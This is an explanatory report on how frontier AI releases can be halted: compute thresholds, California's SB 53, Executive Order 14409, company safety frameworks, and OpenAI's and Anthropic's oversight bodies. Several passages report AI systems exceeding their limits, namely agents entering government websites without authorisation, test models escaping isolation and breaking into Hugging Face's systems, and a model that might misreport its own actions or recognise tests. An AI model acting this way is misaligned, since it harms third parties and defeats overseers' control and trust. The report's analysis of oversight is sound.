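# Who can halt the release of a frontier AI model, and why US and EU law has no approval step before it

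## What a release decision is, and what would count as a gate

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. As of December 2026, neither US nor EU law requires developers to get anyone's approval before releasing one. But in June 2026 the US government used export controls to take two models made by the AI company Anthropic off the market three days after their launch, and later that month OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited a launch at the government's request.

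A government can have the power to stop a particular model without having any procedure for approving models in general. Commentators use "licensing", "review" and "approval" loosely, but who can halt a release depends a good deal on which of these they mean.

### Frontier models and the compute threshold

General-purpose models handle many kinds of task, such as writing code or summarising documents, while older AI software usually did one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than 100 independent experts, explains that developers build these models by adjusting their weights, the strengths of the connections inside a neural network, until the outputs improve. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few companies try. *The Trump Administration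 Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) puts OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind clearly in front, and lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot AI as also building frontier models.

"At or near the highest capability" is a moving standard, and a company needs to know in advance whether a legal duty applies to it. Lawmakers have therefore mostly drawn the line by training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. According to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS, the EU AI Act's heaviest duties for general-purpose models start at 10^25 FLOP, while California and New York set their line ten times higher, at 10^26. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can also designate smaller models for the EU's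 heaviest duties. California's law, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), counts compute from the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text.

Compute is a useful measure because a developer can calculate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for danger. Governor Gavin Newsom made this objection in 2024 when he vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter Californian bill, arguing that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as large ones, or more so. Technical changes have since strengthened the objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes recent gains increasingly to training after the main run and to extra computing when a model is used. SB 53 counts the compute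 used in that later training but not the compute used to run the model.

Outsiders also can't easily check which models exceed the threshold. CSIS reports that in May 2026 the research group Epoch AI tracked only three models above 10^26 FLOP (Grok 3, Grok 4 and GPT-4.5) and about fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. None of the three is from Anthropic, although the company had announced a model with exceptional hacking ability a month earlier. This is probably because outsiders lack the figures, not because the newer models are small.

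On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which takes a different approach. It directs agencies to develop a classified test of cyber capabilities and makes the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models". Such a test is closer to what officials worry about, but nobody can apply it until a model exists, and a developer without access to the classified benchmark has to ask the government whether its model is covered.

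### The stages of release

Release means making a model available to anyone outside the developer, from a few chosen customers to the public. It usually happens in stages. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists gradual release, gated access and hosted access among the strategies a developer can use, and one model may go through several.

Most models start work before any of this. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available for use only within the organisation that developed it. The internal version can differ a lot from the one customers eventually see. Staff may use a "helpful-only" variant that complies with any request, and the system may have permission to change the company's code or launch training runs. Developers increasingly use their most capable models in this way to automate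 AI research, with limited oversight from outside, as Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) note in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*

Outside testing usually comes next. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the company's own teams, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private organisations spent thousands of hours attacking Claude Fable 5's safeguards before its launch. Fable 5 was one of the two models that the government later pulled. Under SB 53, giving a model to a third party mainly for development or evaluation does not count as deploying it, so this kind of testing does not trigger the duties that apply to deployment.

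After giving a model to testers, a developer may give it to trusted partners, which are organisations that get access before the public. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of critical-infrastructure providers, so that they could repair their systems before attackers had similar tools, and withheld it from everyone else. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* (2026) stresses that the company made this choice alone and no regulator could have demanded it. Such a programme already seems to count as deployment under the wording of SB 53, since the partners use the model for their own work. General availability, the stage at which any customer may use the model, can follow within days or not at all.

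Through all these stages, customers normally send requests to a model whose weights stay on computers the developer controls. This makes release partly reversible, because the developer can cut off access and restore it. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and its sister model Mythos 5 in June, and access began returning on 1 July, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Shutting a model down does not undo its earlier effects. Users still know about any software flaws they found with its help, and the company still has any successor the model helped design during internal deployment. Unauthorised users may also get around access restrictions. Just Security mentions reports that some had got into Mythos within weeks of its announcement.

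Publishing the weights is the one step that a developer cannot undo. Anyone can then download the model, run it privately and modify it, as happened when DeepSeek released a model openly in January 2025. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that open-weight models "cannot be recalled once released" and that users can remove their safeguards more easily than those of hosted models. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes the resulting spread of risk as irreversible. An order would still bind the developer, but it would not affect copies that others had already downloaded. Any effective control on open weights therefore has to come before publication, whereas control on a hosted model can come afterwards, though waiting has drawbacks.

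### Approval and four things that resemble it

A pre-deployment gate is a legal rule that forbids a developer from releasing a model until another body has approved it. People often use the same name for four other arrangements. One way to tell them apart is to ask what happens if the authority never replies.

| Arrangement | If the authority never replies | Example in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
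| Approval before release | The launch cannot go ahead | None for frontier models in US or EU law |
| Duty to notify | The launch goes ahead | Incident reports to California's Office of Emergency Services |
| Duty to publish | The launch goes ahead once the document is online | California's transparency report |
| Voluntary testing | The launch goes ahead | The framework under Executive Order 14409 |
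| Stop order after release | The model stays on the market | The June 2026 export control directive |

Regulators of medicines and aircraft operate gates. A company must satisfy the regulator before selling its product, so a delay by the regulator keeps the product off the market. Executive Order 14409 disclaims such a gate in section 3(c), which provides that nothing in the section authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. An article in Just Security argues that the president could not have created such a requirement by order without relying on an existing statute or getting a new one from Congress.

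A duty to notify gives an authority information and leaves it to decide what, if anything, to do next. Under SB 53, developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The largest developers must also send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months. Neither requirement delays a release, but both may matter a great deal to a body with the power to stop models, because it can hardly act on a danger it doesn't know about.

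The duty to publish is easier to mistake for a gate because it applies at release, but no official has to read the report first. SB 53 requires a transparency report "before, or concurrently with" the deployment of a new frontier model, so a developer can publish the report and the model at the same time. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and the results. A developer that omits the report can face a civil penalty.

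A large developer must also publish and follow a safety framework that states which dangerous capabilities the developer looks for and how it responds to them. If a developer promises in its framework not to release a model with a certain capability, breaking that promise would break the law. This makes the framework a gate of a kind, but the company designs it, operates it and may rewrite it, provided it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) reports that California, New York and Illinois have all built their frontier laws around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Just Security notes that the Californian and New York laws give regulators no power to halt a deployment.

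Voluntary testing may be less optional in practice than it is in law. The executive order describes a framework in which developers "would be able to" give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The order does not penalise developers that decline. However, when OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 on 26 June, two weeks after the action against Anthropic, it said it was starting with a small group of partners at the government's request. On 8 July the news site Axios reported that the administration had given a "green light" for a broad launch.

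The Center for American Progress concludes that the programme is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached much the same view in June, calling the order a de facto regime of involuntary licensing. Their agreement carries some weight, since the first is a critic of the administration and the second comes from a different part of the political spectrum. But both reason from very few cases, and in the one that looks most like approval, OpenAI complied, so nobody outside the government knows what would have happened had it refused. The framework might settle part of the question, but *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) found in mid-October that the administration had still not released it. Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent sources. The safest description is that US law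 contains no gate, and that officials have at least once obtained roughly what a gate would have given them.

A stop order is a binding order to delay, restrict or withdraw a particular model, whether or not anyone had to approve it first. It can be issued before a launch, but the cases that cause confusion happen afterward. Unlike a gate, which puts the burden on the developer, a stop order after launch requires the authority to learn of a problem, find a legal power that covers it and act while customers keep using the model. That power may come from a law that wasn't written for AI, and the order can affect more people than its terms cover. The June directive, for example, barred access by foreign nationals, and Anthropic disabled the models for all customers to comply.

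### Five questions for every power

Boards, business partners, federal agencies, states and European regulators all have some power over a release. Their powers can be compared by asking who decides, what triggers the power, when it takes effect, what the decision-maker can order, and who can overturn the decision.

A law's name often doesn't make clear who decides. Under Executive Order 14409, the NSA's director determines which models are covered, while the Commerce Department, which houses the government's main civilian testers of AI models, is only consulted.

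A trigger can be a quantity such as compute or revenue, a test result, an incident, or a legal event. One such event is "placing on the market", which means first supplying a model in the EU in the course of business. This trigger suits ordinary products, which have little effect until someone sells them. Kwon and Casper argue that it suits frontier models badly, because a company can put them to consequential use long before a sale. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) acknowledges that it is unsettled how far the Act covers such internal use.

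Any rule about when to decide involves a trade-off. An early decision prevents more harm if it is right, but rests on weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results in tests before deployment do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world, and adds that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. A later decision can draw on what users have done with the model, but may be useless if the weights are already public.

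Powers differ in what they can order, even when they come from the same statute. A fine for a missing document may deter a careless launch, but it does not remove the model, as an order to withdraw it would.

A court, a legislature or the body that made a release decision might be able to reverse it. Executive Order 14409 expressly creates no right enforceable against the government in court, so a developer unhappy with its treatment under the framework has little basis to sue under the order itself. The June controls ended when the Commerce Department lifted them. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to guarantee judicial review of any such restriction and perhaps keep the power to override it.

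### An invented case

The powers are easier to compare when applied to the same facts. Suppose a developer based in California, with annual revenue above $500 million, plans to launch a new model on 1 March 2027. The developer used 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train the model, and its own tests show that the model has serious hacking ability.

The compute figure is three times the California and New York threshold and thirty times the European one, so the model is clearly covered on compute. The company is a "large frontier developer" under SB 53 if it and its affiliates earned the stated revenue in 2026, because the test is based on the preceding calendar year. By March 2027, SB 53 will have been in force for over a year and New York's law for about two months. The model's hacking ability is relevant to the federal framework, which uses cyber capability as its criterion, but the company cannot tell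 from its own results whether the model would cross the classified threshold.

Those results are also known only inside the company at first. Its executives can postpone the launch today for any reason or none, but anyone else first has to find out that there is something to stop. The facts leave open whether the company will host the model or publish its weights, so where that changes the answer, the analysis has to cover both cases.

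## How developers decide to release a model

The developer is the first to decide whether to release a model, and often the only one, because no law requires anyone else's approval. Many leading companies have published safety frameworks that describe how they make this decision. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, counted twelve such frameworks in December 2025. By then, twenty companies had promised to write one.

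### From the first tests to the launch

Developers first test a model's capabilities, typically during training, before deployment and afterwards. Testers try to bring out the model's full capabilities, since a weak attempt can make a dangerous model look safe. But Anthropic (2026) admits in its log of policy changes that some tests in the first year of its framework lacked basic techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. The company thought it unlikely that it had badly underestimated its models.

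Staff then compare the results with thresholds the company set in advance. Most thresholds describe what a model could help somebody do, though xAI, which makes Grok, and the coding company Magic rely more on benchmark scores. OpenAI tracks three categories: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model counts as "High" in a category if it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and as "Critical" if it could open an unprecedented route. In biology, for example, a model is High if it gives novices meaningful help in making known biological or chemical threats, beyond what the tools they had in 2021 provided. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists three sets of them, covering misuse, machine-learning research and misalignment (roughly, a model acting on aims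 its developers did not intend).

Because the thresholds are mostly described in words, someone has to judge whether a model has crossed one, and this can take time. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that Astra, an unreleased model, might be Critical for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, after several evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed the classification, which the company had never given a model before. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

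The classification determines which safeguards the company needs. OpenAI's framework requires them before deployment for a High model and during development for a Critical model, even if the company has no plans to release it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes the work in stages. Researchers keep a new model in isolated computing environments, then test its alignment and watch it closely once staff begin using it, and add protections against misuse at scale when outsiders get access. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20% of compute.

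Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective from July, lists the company's own plans alongside its recommendations for the whole industry. The two are similar for models that could help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic uses classifiers (separate models that screen for dangerous requests and answers), exempts some trusted users from them, and pays people who find ways around them. For models that could help a well-funded team design new weapons, Anthropic recommends that developers be able to resist even well-resourced attackers who try to misuse or steal a model, but it promises only that its own protections will be at least as strong as its current ones and cover a wider range of uses. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the industry-wide recommendations "unilaterally".

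Developers then review the model internally. At OpenAI, a group of leaders from across the company, the Safety Advisory Group, approves the descriptions of possible threats and recommends safeguards for each model. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership "can approve or reject these recommendations", and a board committee oversees the decisions. The framework therefore allows the company to launch a model even if the experts closest to the evidence disagree.

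At Anthropic, the chief executive shares the decision with a safety official, the Responsible Scaling Officer. After the company's experts draft a Risk Report and other staff look for weaknesses in it, the two decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to deploy. The officer is an employee who is also responsible for carrying out and interpreting the company's Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic does not specify what happens if the two disagree. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. They must approve the report only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose.

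These reports come out every three to six months, not with each model. A model launched between reports still needs the officer's approval, and Anthropic publishes a separate analysis if the model is significantly more capable than those already covered. The policy requires an outside review only when the Trust asks for one, or when a report covers a model past the threshold for automating AI research and omits information readers need to judge the risk. The reviewers have 30 days to comment, and the policy does not yet require them to finish before the board and Trust review the report. They may publish their disagreement but have no power to delay a launch.

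The last step before customers get the model is mostly paperwork. The company writes a system card, a public document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, and publishes it with the transparency report that California requires.

### What companies promise about stopping

OpenAI's central promise is not to deploy models at the High level "until the associated risks that they pose are sufficiently minimized". Its framework has a similar rule for Critical models during development. The commitment to wait is real, but its strength depends on what counts as "sufficiently" minimized, and the leadership that wants to launch the model also decides when the safeguards are good enough.

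Meta's wording is blunter and its bar is higher. Meta says "we will stop development" if a model reaches its critical threshold and the company cannot mitigate the risk. xAI's framework is looser and describes thresholds and procedures that the company "may utilize". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks, including those of Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. It found conditions for halting development in eight, but not in xAI's. The count is a year old, and Anthropic has since rewritten the policy that was counted.

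OpenAI could also relax its own requirements. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says that if a competitor "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed, then announce the adjustment publicly, satisfy itself that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the competitor's. Outsiders could see whether OpenAI had made the announcement, but the other three conditions depend on OpenAI's own assessment, made when a competitor already has a product on the market.

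Anthropic has moved further from its original position. The first version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A 2025 version left room for measures short of a pause. If the company could not implement the required safeguards immediately, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were ready.

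The February 2026 rewrite replaced the general promise with conditional ones. Anthropic now commits to delay in two situations, both involving models it calls "highly capable". A model qualifies if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at competitive cost, or if it coincides with a dramatic acceleration of AI progress. Such an acceleration is roughly a doubling in the pace of progress that Anthropic observes or expects and that automation could plausibly explain.

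In the first situation, Anthropic has or is about to have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon. It will then "delay AI development and deployment as needed" until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that kind of argument, and it will wait until its own precautions match theirs.

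Neither covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is arguably both the most likely case and the most dangerous. Anthropic left it out deliberately. It argues that if a careful developer stops alone, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. The argument has some merit. A company that expects to break an absolute promise under pressure does better to admit it beforehand, and Anthropic does require its board and Trust to approve a decision that relies on what competitors are doing. But the argument also serves Anthropic's commercial interest in continuing to sell models, and Anthropic concedes that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen".

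The choice of thresholds matters as much as the promises attached to them. The invented developer has a model that is good at hacking and plans to launch it in March 2027. Under a framework like OpenAI's, which tracks hacking as a category, a High rating would delay the launch until the safeguards were in place. A framework like Anthropic's might not delay it, because none of the four thresholds in Anthropic's policy is specifically about cyberattacks. They cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The executives could still postpone the launch, since according to the Anthropic log the company remains free to pause in any circumstances it thinks appropriate, but no hacking threshold would require them to.

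### Models that companies held back

This is more or less what happened in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. The changelog lists no hacking threshold added or removed between the February rewrite and July, so the policy in force in April probably had none either. Anthropic therefore seems to have been more cautious than its published thresholds required, since they would not have prevented it from selling the model to everyone.

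OpenAI's clearest example of delaying a release is GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to Astra. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) reports that the company held the model back on 28 September because it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems. The new version was more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had not yet balanced that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026) adds that internal tests had raised doubts about whether the model stayed within its authorised limits and reported its own actions accurately.

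A week earlier OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models, after disclosing that some of its AI agents had exceeded their instructions and entered government websites without authorisation. OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI gave up at least a planned launch through these decisions, which show that internal tests can stop a release, though not that they would have done so at a less eventful time. The announcement came the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump, when several of them, including OpenAI's own chief executive, were calling for a slowdown.

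Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that on 30 November the company put off the public release of its latest model and limited its use by employees. Without matching safeguards, bad actors were more likely to misuse the model, and the model was more likely to take unauthorised actions such as hacking. In an essay published that day, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Its classifiers for catching misuse were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

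Johnson puts the delay at six weeks, and Amodei warned that it could be longer "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January". The pause on general release lasts until the classifiers improve. Anthropic has not published criteria for ending either the delay or the pause, such as a detection rate the classifiers must reach or a test the model must pass. So if the company launches in January, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards met the standard or the company lowered it. Some evaluators may be better able to tell, because Anthropic has given METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture "employee-like access" to its models, though Johnson does not suggest that they can veto a launch.

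Anthropic dropped its old promise on the grounds that stopping alone could make the world less safe. Nine months later, in November, it held back its models without waiting for its competitors to do the same. Amodei, who also wants new legislation on pauses, hoped this example would push other companies to call for a larger halt. A leading developer can evidently withstand a delay of some weeks, but it might not withstand a pause of a year, which no frontier developer has yet tried.

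### David Robinson's account

Companies naturally publicise the occasions on which they were careful, but David Robinson also saw ordinary launches at OpenAI. He worked there for three and a half years, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier-model launches before resigning in 2026. Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'* (2026) summarises the essay he published in The Atlantic on 3 October. Robinson wrote that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without reaching the level of care he thinks the technology needs. He wants safeguards closer to those of nuclear power and aviation.

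Robinson mainly criticizes what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system and strengthening its safeguards when problems emerge. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as saying that the company "has thrived by trial and error". Real use reveals faults that tests miss, which is a serious argument for the method, but this approach works less well when the first error is severe.

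OpenAI replied that it was making sure its models did not become more capable than it could manage, and that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". It had done both in the preceding two weeks. But the reply doesn't fully answer Robinson's argument that safeguards tend to follow problems, because the September training pause came after agents had entered government websites. The delay to GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence for OpenAI, because the company acted on internal tests before any customer had the model.

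Robinson is one witness, and he left because he disagreed. Press reports of his essay describe a culture but do not identify a launch that broke the framework. Still, his account is hard to dismiss because he prepared the safety reports, and few people have seen as many of these decisions from the inside.

OpenAI's reorganisations have also made it harder for outsiders to tell who does this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) drew on a Financial Times report that responsibility for areas such as biological and cyber risk had passed to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied having disbanded its Preparedness team, and said that the research leaders for these areas all reported to Jain. The new arrangement is not in dispute and could work well, but The Next Web lists three earlier OpenAI teams with safety-related missions that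 the company dissolved or that ended between May 2024 and February 2026. A safety group can carry out the tasks a framework gives it only if it has enough people, time and standing, and the framework's text cannot guarantee any of these.

### Whether a framework binds a company that can amend it

Anthropic has published nine versions of its policy since 2023, five of them between February and July 2026. In April the company gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. But in July it narrowed the group of employees guaranteed to see the unredacted Risk Reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people, because some of the information had become too sensitive to share so widely.

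An older amendment is more awkward because it extended a deadline that Anthropic had missed. In 2024 the company disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. The new version of the policy extended the interval to six months because, Anthropic said, the shorter one led to rushed and poorer tests. This may well have been right, and the public knows about the lapse only because Anthropic reported it. But readers have to take the company's reasons for the change on trust.

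In a similar case, OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026 as Astra approached the framework's Critical threshold. The timing is only weak evidence that the company was relaxing its standards, because it classified Astra as Critical two weeks later, and Constantin reports the rewriting alongside costly new monitoring.

Amending a framework takes some effort. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have to propose the change, and the board has to approve it after consulting the Trust. The company has to publish the new text, with a record of what changed, by the day it takes effect. The two executives therefore could not quickly rewrite the policy on their own to allow a launch that would breach it. The policy constrains them somewhat, but it hardly constrains the company as a whole, which can amend it through this process.

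However, the executives may seldom need an amendment, because much of the current text requires "a strong argument" that a risk is under control, and the same two people decide whether an argument is strong. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may differ greatly over what counts as good risk assessment, and writes that it would probably be best for third parties to judge whether every frontier developer's case is adequate.

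State laws can make a company's framework enforceable, but it matters which document the law covers. When Anthropic (2026) announced the February rewrite of its policy, it called the policy a "voluntary framework". It deals with California's requirements in separate compliance documents. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California's law and its public summary for the EU's code of practice. The Preparedness Framework continues alongside it and includes, according to OpenAI (2026), "internal practices that go beyond current legal requirements". The two overlap in places, but if a promise to hold back a model appears only in the voluntary document, a regulator enforcing the duty to follow the official one may be unable to hold the company to it.

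## Boards, trusts and business partners that can hold a release

A developer can amend its own safety framework, and its leaders can overrule their safety staff, so a hold on a launch is firm only if it comes from people those leaders don't control. Some developers have such people, whose powers rest on charters, contracts and settlements. These differ between companies, and much of the detail is private.

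### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI has the most explicit arrangement. Its board formed the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was one of the committee's four original members. OpenAI (2024) said the committee would make recommendations to the full board. Peters reported in The Verge that in September 2024 OpenAI gave the committee, "along with the full board", the authority to delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Altman was no longer a member, and the new chair was Zico Kolter, head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University.

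A board can take back a power it has granted, but OpenAI's 2025 restructuring made that harder. OpenAI wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities such as OpenAI's parent, agreed not to object in return for a set of commitments.

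Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the committee belongs to the nonprofit parent of the company that builds the models. It can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models", even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the launch. If the invented developer had such a committee, its members could hold the March launch over the model's hacking ability even if the framework had no hacking threshold.

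The company's charter must also bar its directors from considering stockholders' financial interests when deciding safety and security matters. Delaware obtained largely the same terms. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) announced them in a Statement of No Objection, the document that let the restructuring proceed.

The California agreement also promises the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, through a contract between the nonprofit and the company. Such a right could require the committee's consent before a release, but OpenAI has not published the contract. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of the restructuring, points out that the company has not explained what it counts as a safety and security matter. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether every major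 launch needs the committee's consent or can go ahead unless the committee intervenes.

The attorneys general did not get the power to stop a model themselves. California gets regular meetings with OpenAI's leaders and advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority. It can take disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco, and neither side can end the agreement alone. The state would have a fairly clear case if OpenAI launched a model that the committee had halted, but a much weaker one if the committee had chosen not to act, because the agreement does not oblige the committee to use its authority.

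When the terms came out, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory", saying there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter's testimony in May 2026, in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, is some evidence to the contrary. He said that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and that its requests for more data before a final review had delayed a model on many other occasions. Not For Private Gain, which quotes the transcript, adds that Kolter reported no pushback.

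This is sworn testimony from the person best placed to know, so the power has been more than a formality. But the public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The lack of pushback may mean that managers respect the committee, or that it has not yet asked them to give up much.

It is also unclear what part the committee played in the delays of late 2026. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that it had held up parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. It released the model two days later as GPT-6 Astra. Neither that announcement nor OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for the launch mentions the committee. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) attributes the later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra to concerns among the company's researchers. The committee may well have reviewed both models without being mentioned, since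 OpenAI's framework gives it oversight of such decisions.

### What could weaken the committee

The committee depends on management for most of what it knows. Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives. This keeps him as informed as the directors, but it doesn't help if management tells them too little. OpenAI's board has had this problem before. Shivon Zilis, a former director, testified that the board had "voiced extreme concern" that ChatGPT was released without any communication with the board, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*.

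Musk's lawyer went further, alleging that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. Asked to assume that this was true, an expert on nonprofits said that no board could accept such conduct (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The court later dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU, *Live updates*), so the allegation deserves less weight than Zilis's first-hand account.

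In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from an isolated environment and broken into the systems of the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's responders had linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes. OpenAI has said that the committee will oversee its investigation. The California attorney general's office is also investigating, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the agreement's first year.

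The committee's members are part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them supervise the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation, even though the committee belongs to it. The nonprofit could obtain staff for the committee, because the California agreement obliges the company to supply the staff and resources the nonprofit reasonably needs, free of charge, and lets the nonprofit's board make the final decision if the two disagree.

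Nine of the eleven directors of the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, also sit on the company's board. The exceptions are Kolter and Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who once led alignment work at OpenAI and now advises CAISI, the US government's AI testing body. The Foundation appointed Christiano in September 2026 and made him a non-voting observer on the company's board. *OpenAI Report Card* calls the appointment the bare minimum, since the agreement required a second nonprofit-only director by late October. That seems a little ungenerous, because Christiano also joined the committee, which the agreement did not require.

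Some directors also have business with OpenAI. Adam D'Angelo, one of the four committee members named in September 2024, runs Quora. Quora's chatbot service, Poe, is a major OpenAI customer, according to Not For Private Gain.

Committee members have little protection if they become unpopular. Kolter was the only person besides the attorney general named in the California agreement (Fortune, 2025), but the agreement makes him chair only as of the restructuring. It requires notice of changes to the committee's authority, but not to its membership. OpenAI's history suggests that this lack of protection matters. In November 2023 its board dismissed Altman, as it was entitled to do. Most of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, investors pressed for his return, and he was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

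### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's equivalent is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's charter gives them a special class of shares with the right to elect some of the directors, and Anthropic said in 2023 that they would eventually elect a majority. In 2025 they used this right to put Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings on the board. The trustees can influence a release through the directors they choose, but they have no general power to approve or halt one.

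Electing directors is a slow way to stop a model's release. If the invented developer had only a trust of this kind, trustees who learned of the hacking results in January would have to persuade the board, or replace enough of its members, before 1 March. A board that expects to answer to the trustees may be more careful from the start, but outsiders can't easily observe that.

The Trust comes closest to a veto under the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires its approval when a risk report relies on the marginal-risk argument. The Trust is not publicly known to have ever refused. This power is less secure than its right to elect directors, because the board can amend the policy without the Trust's consent.

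Anthropic's share listing in November 2026 adds outside pressure on its directors, because more stockholders can now sue over a costly delay or a reckless launch. Delaware law requires the directors of a public benefit corporation to balance stockholders' financial interests against the public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. OpenAI's directors must leave stockholders' financial interests out of safety decisions, but the statute contains no such general instruction for Anthropic's directors. To sue over the balance, stockholders need 2% of the shares in an unlisted company, but in a listed one shares worth $2 million are enough. Courts still give disinterested directors wide discretion.

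The 2023 arrangement also let a large enough supermajority of stockholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. If that override still applies after the listing, the Trust's independence depends partly on who buys the shares. Dispersed public shareholders are harder to organise than a few early investors, but they may care less about the Trust's purpose.

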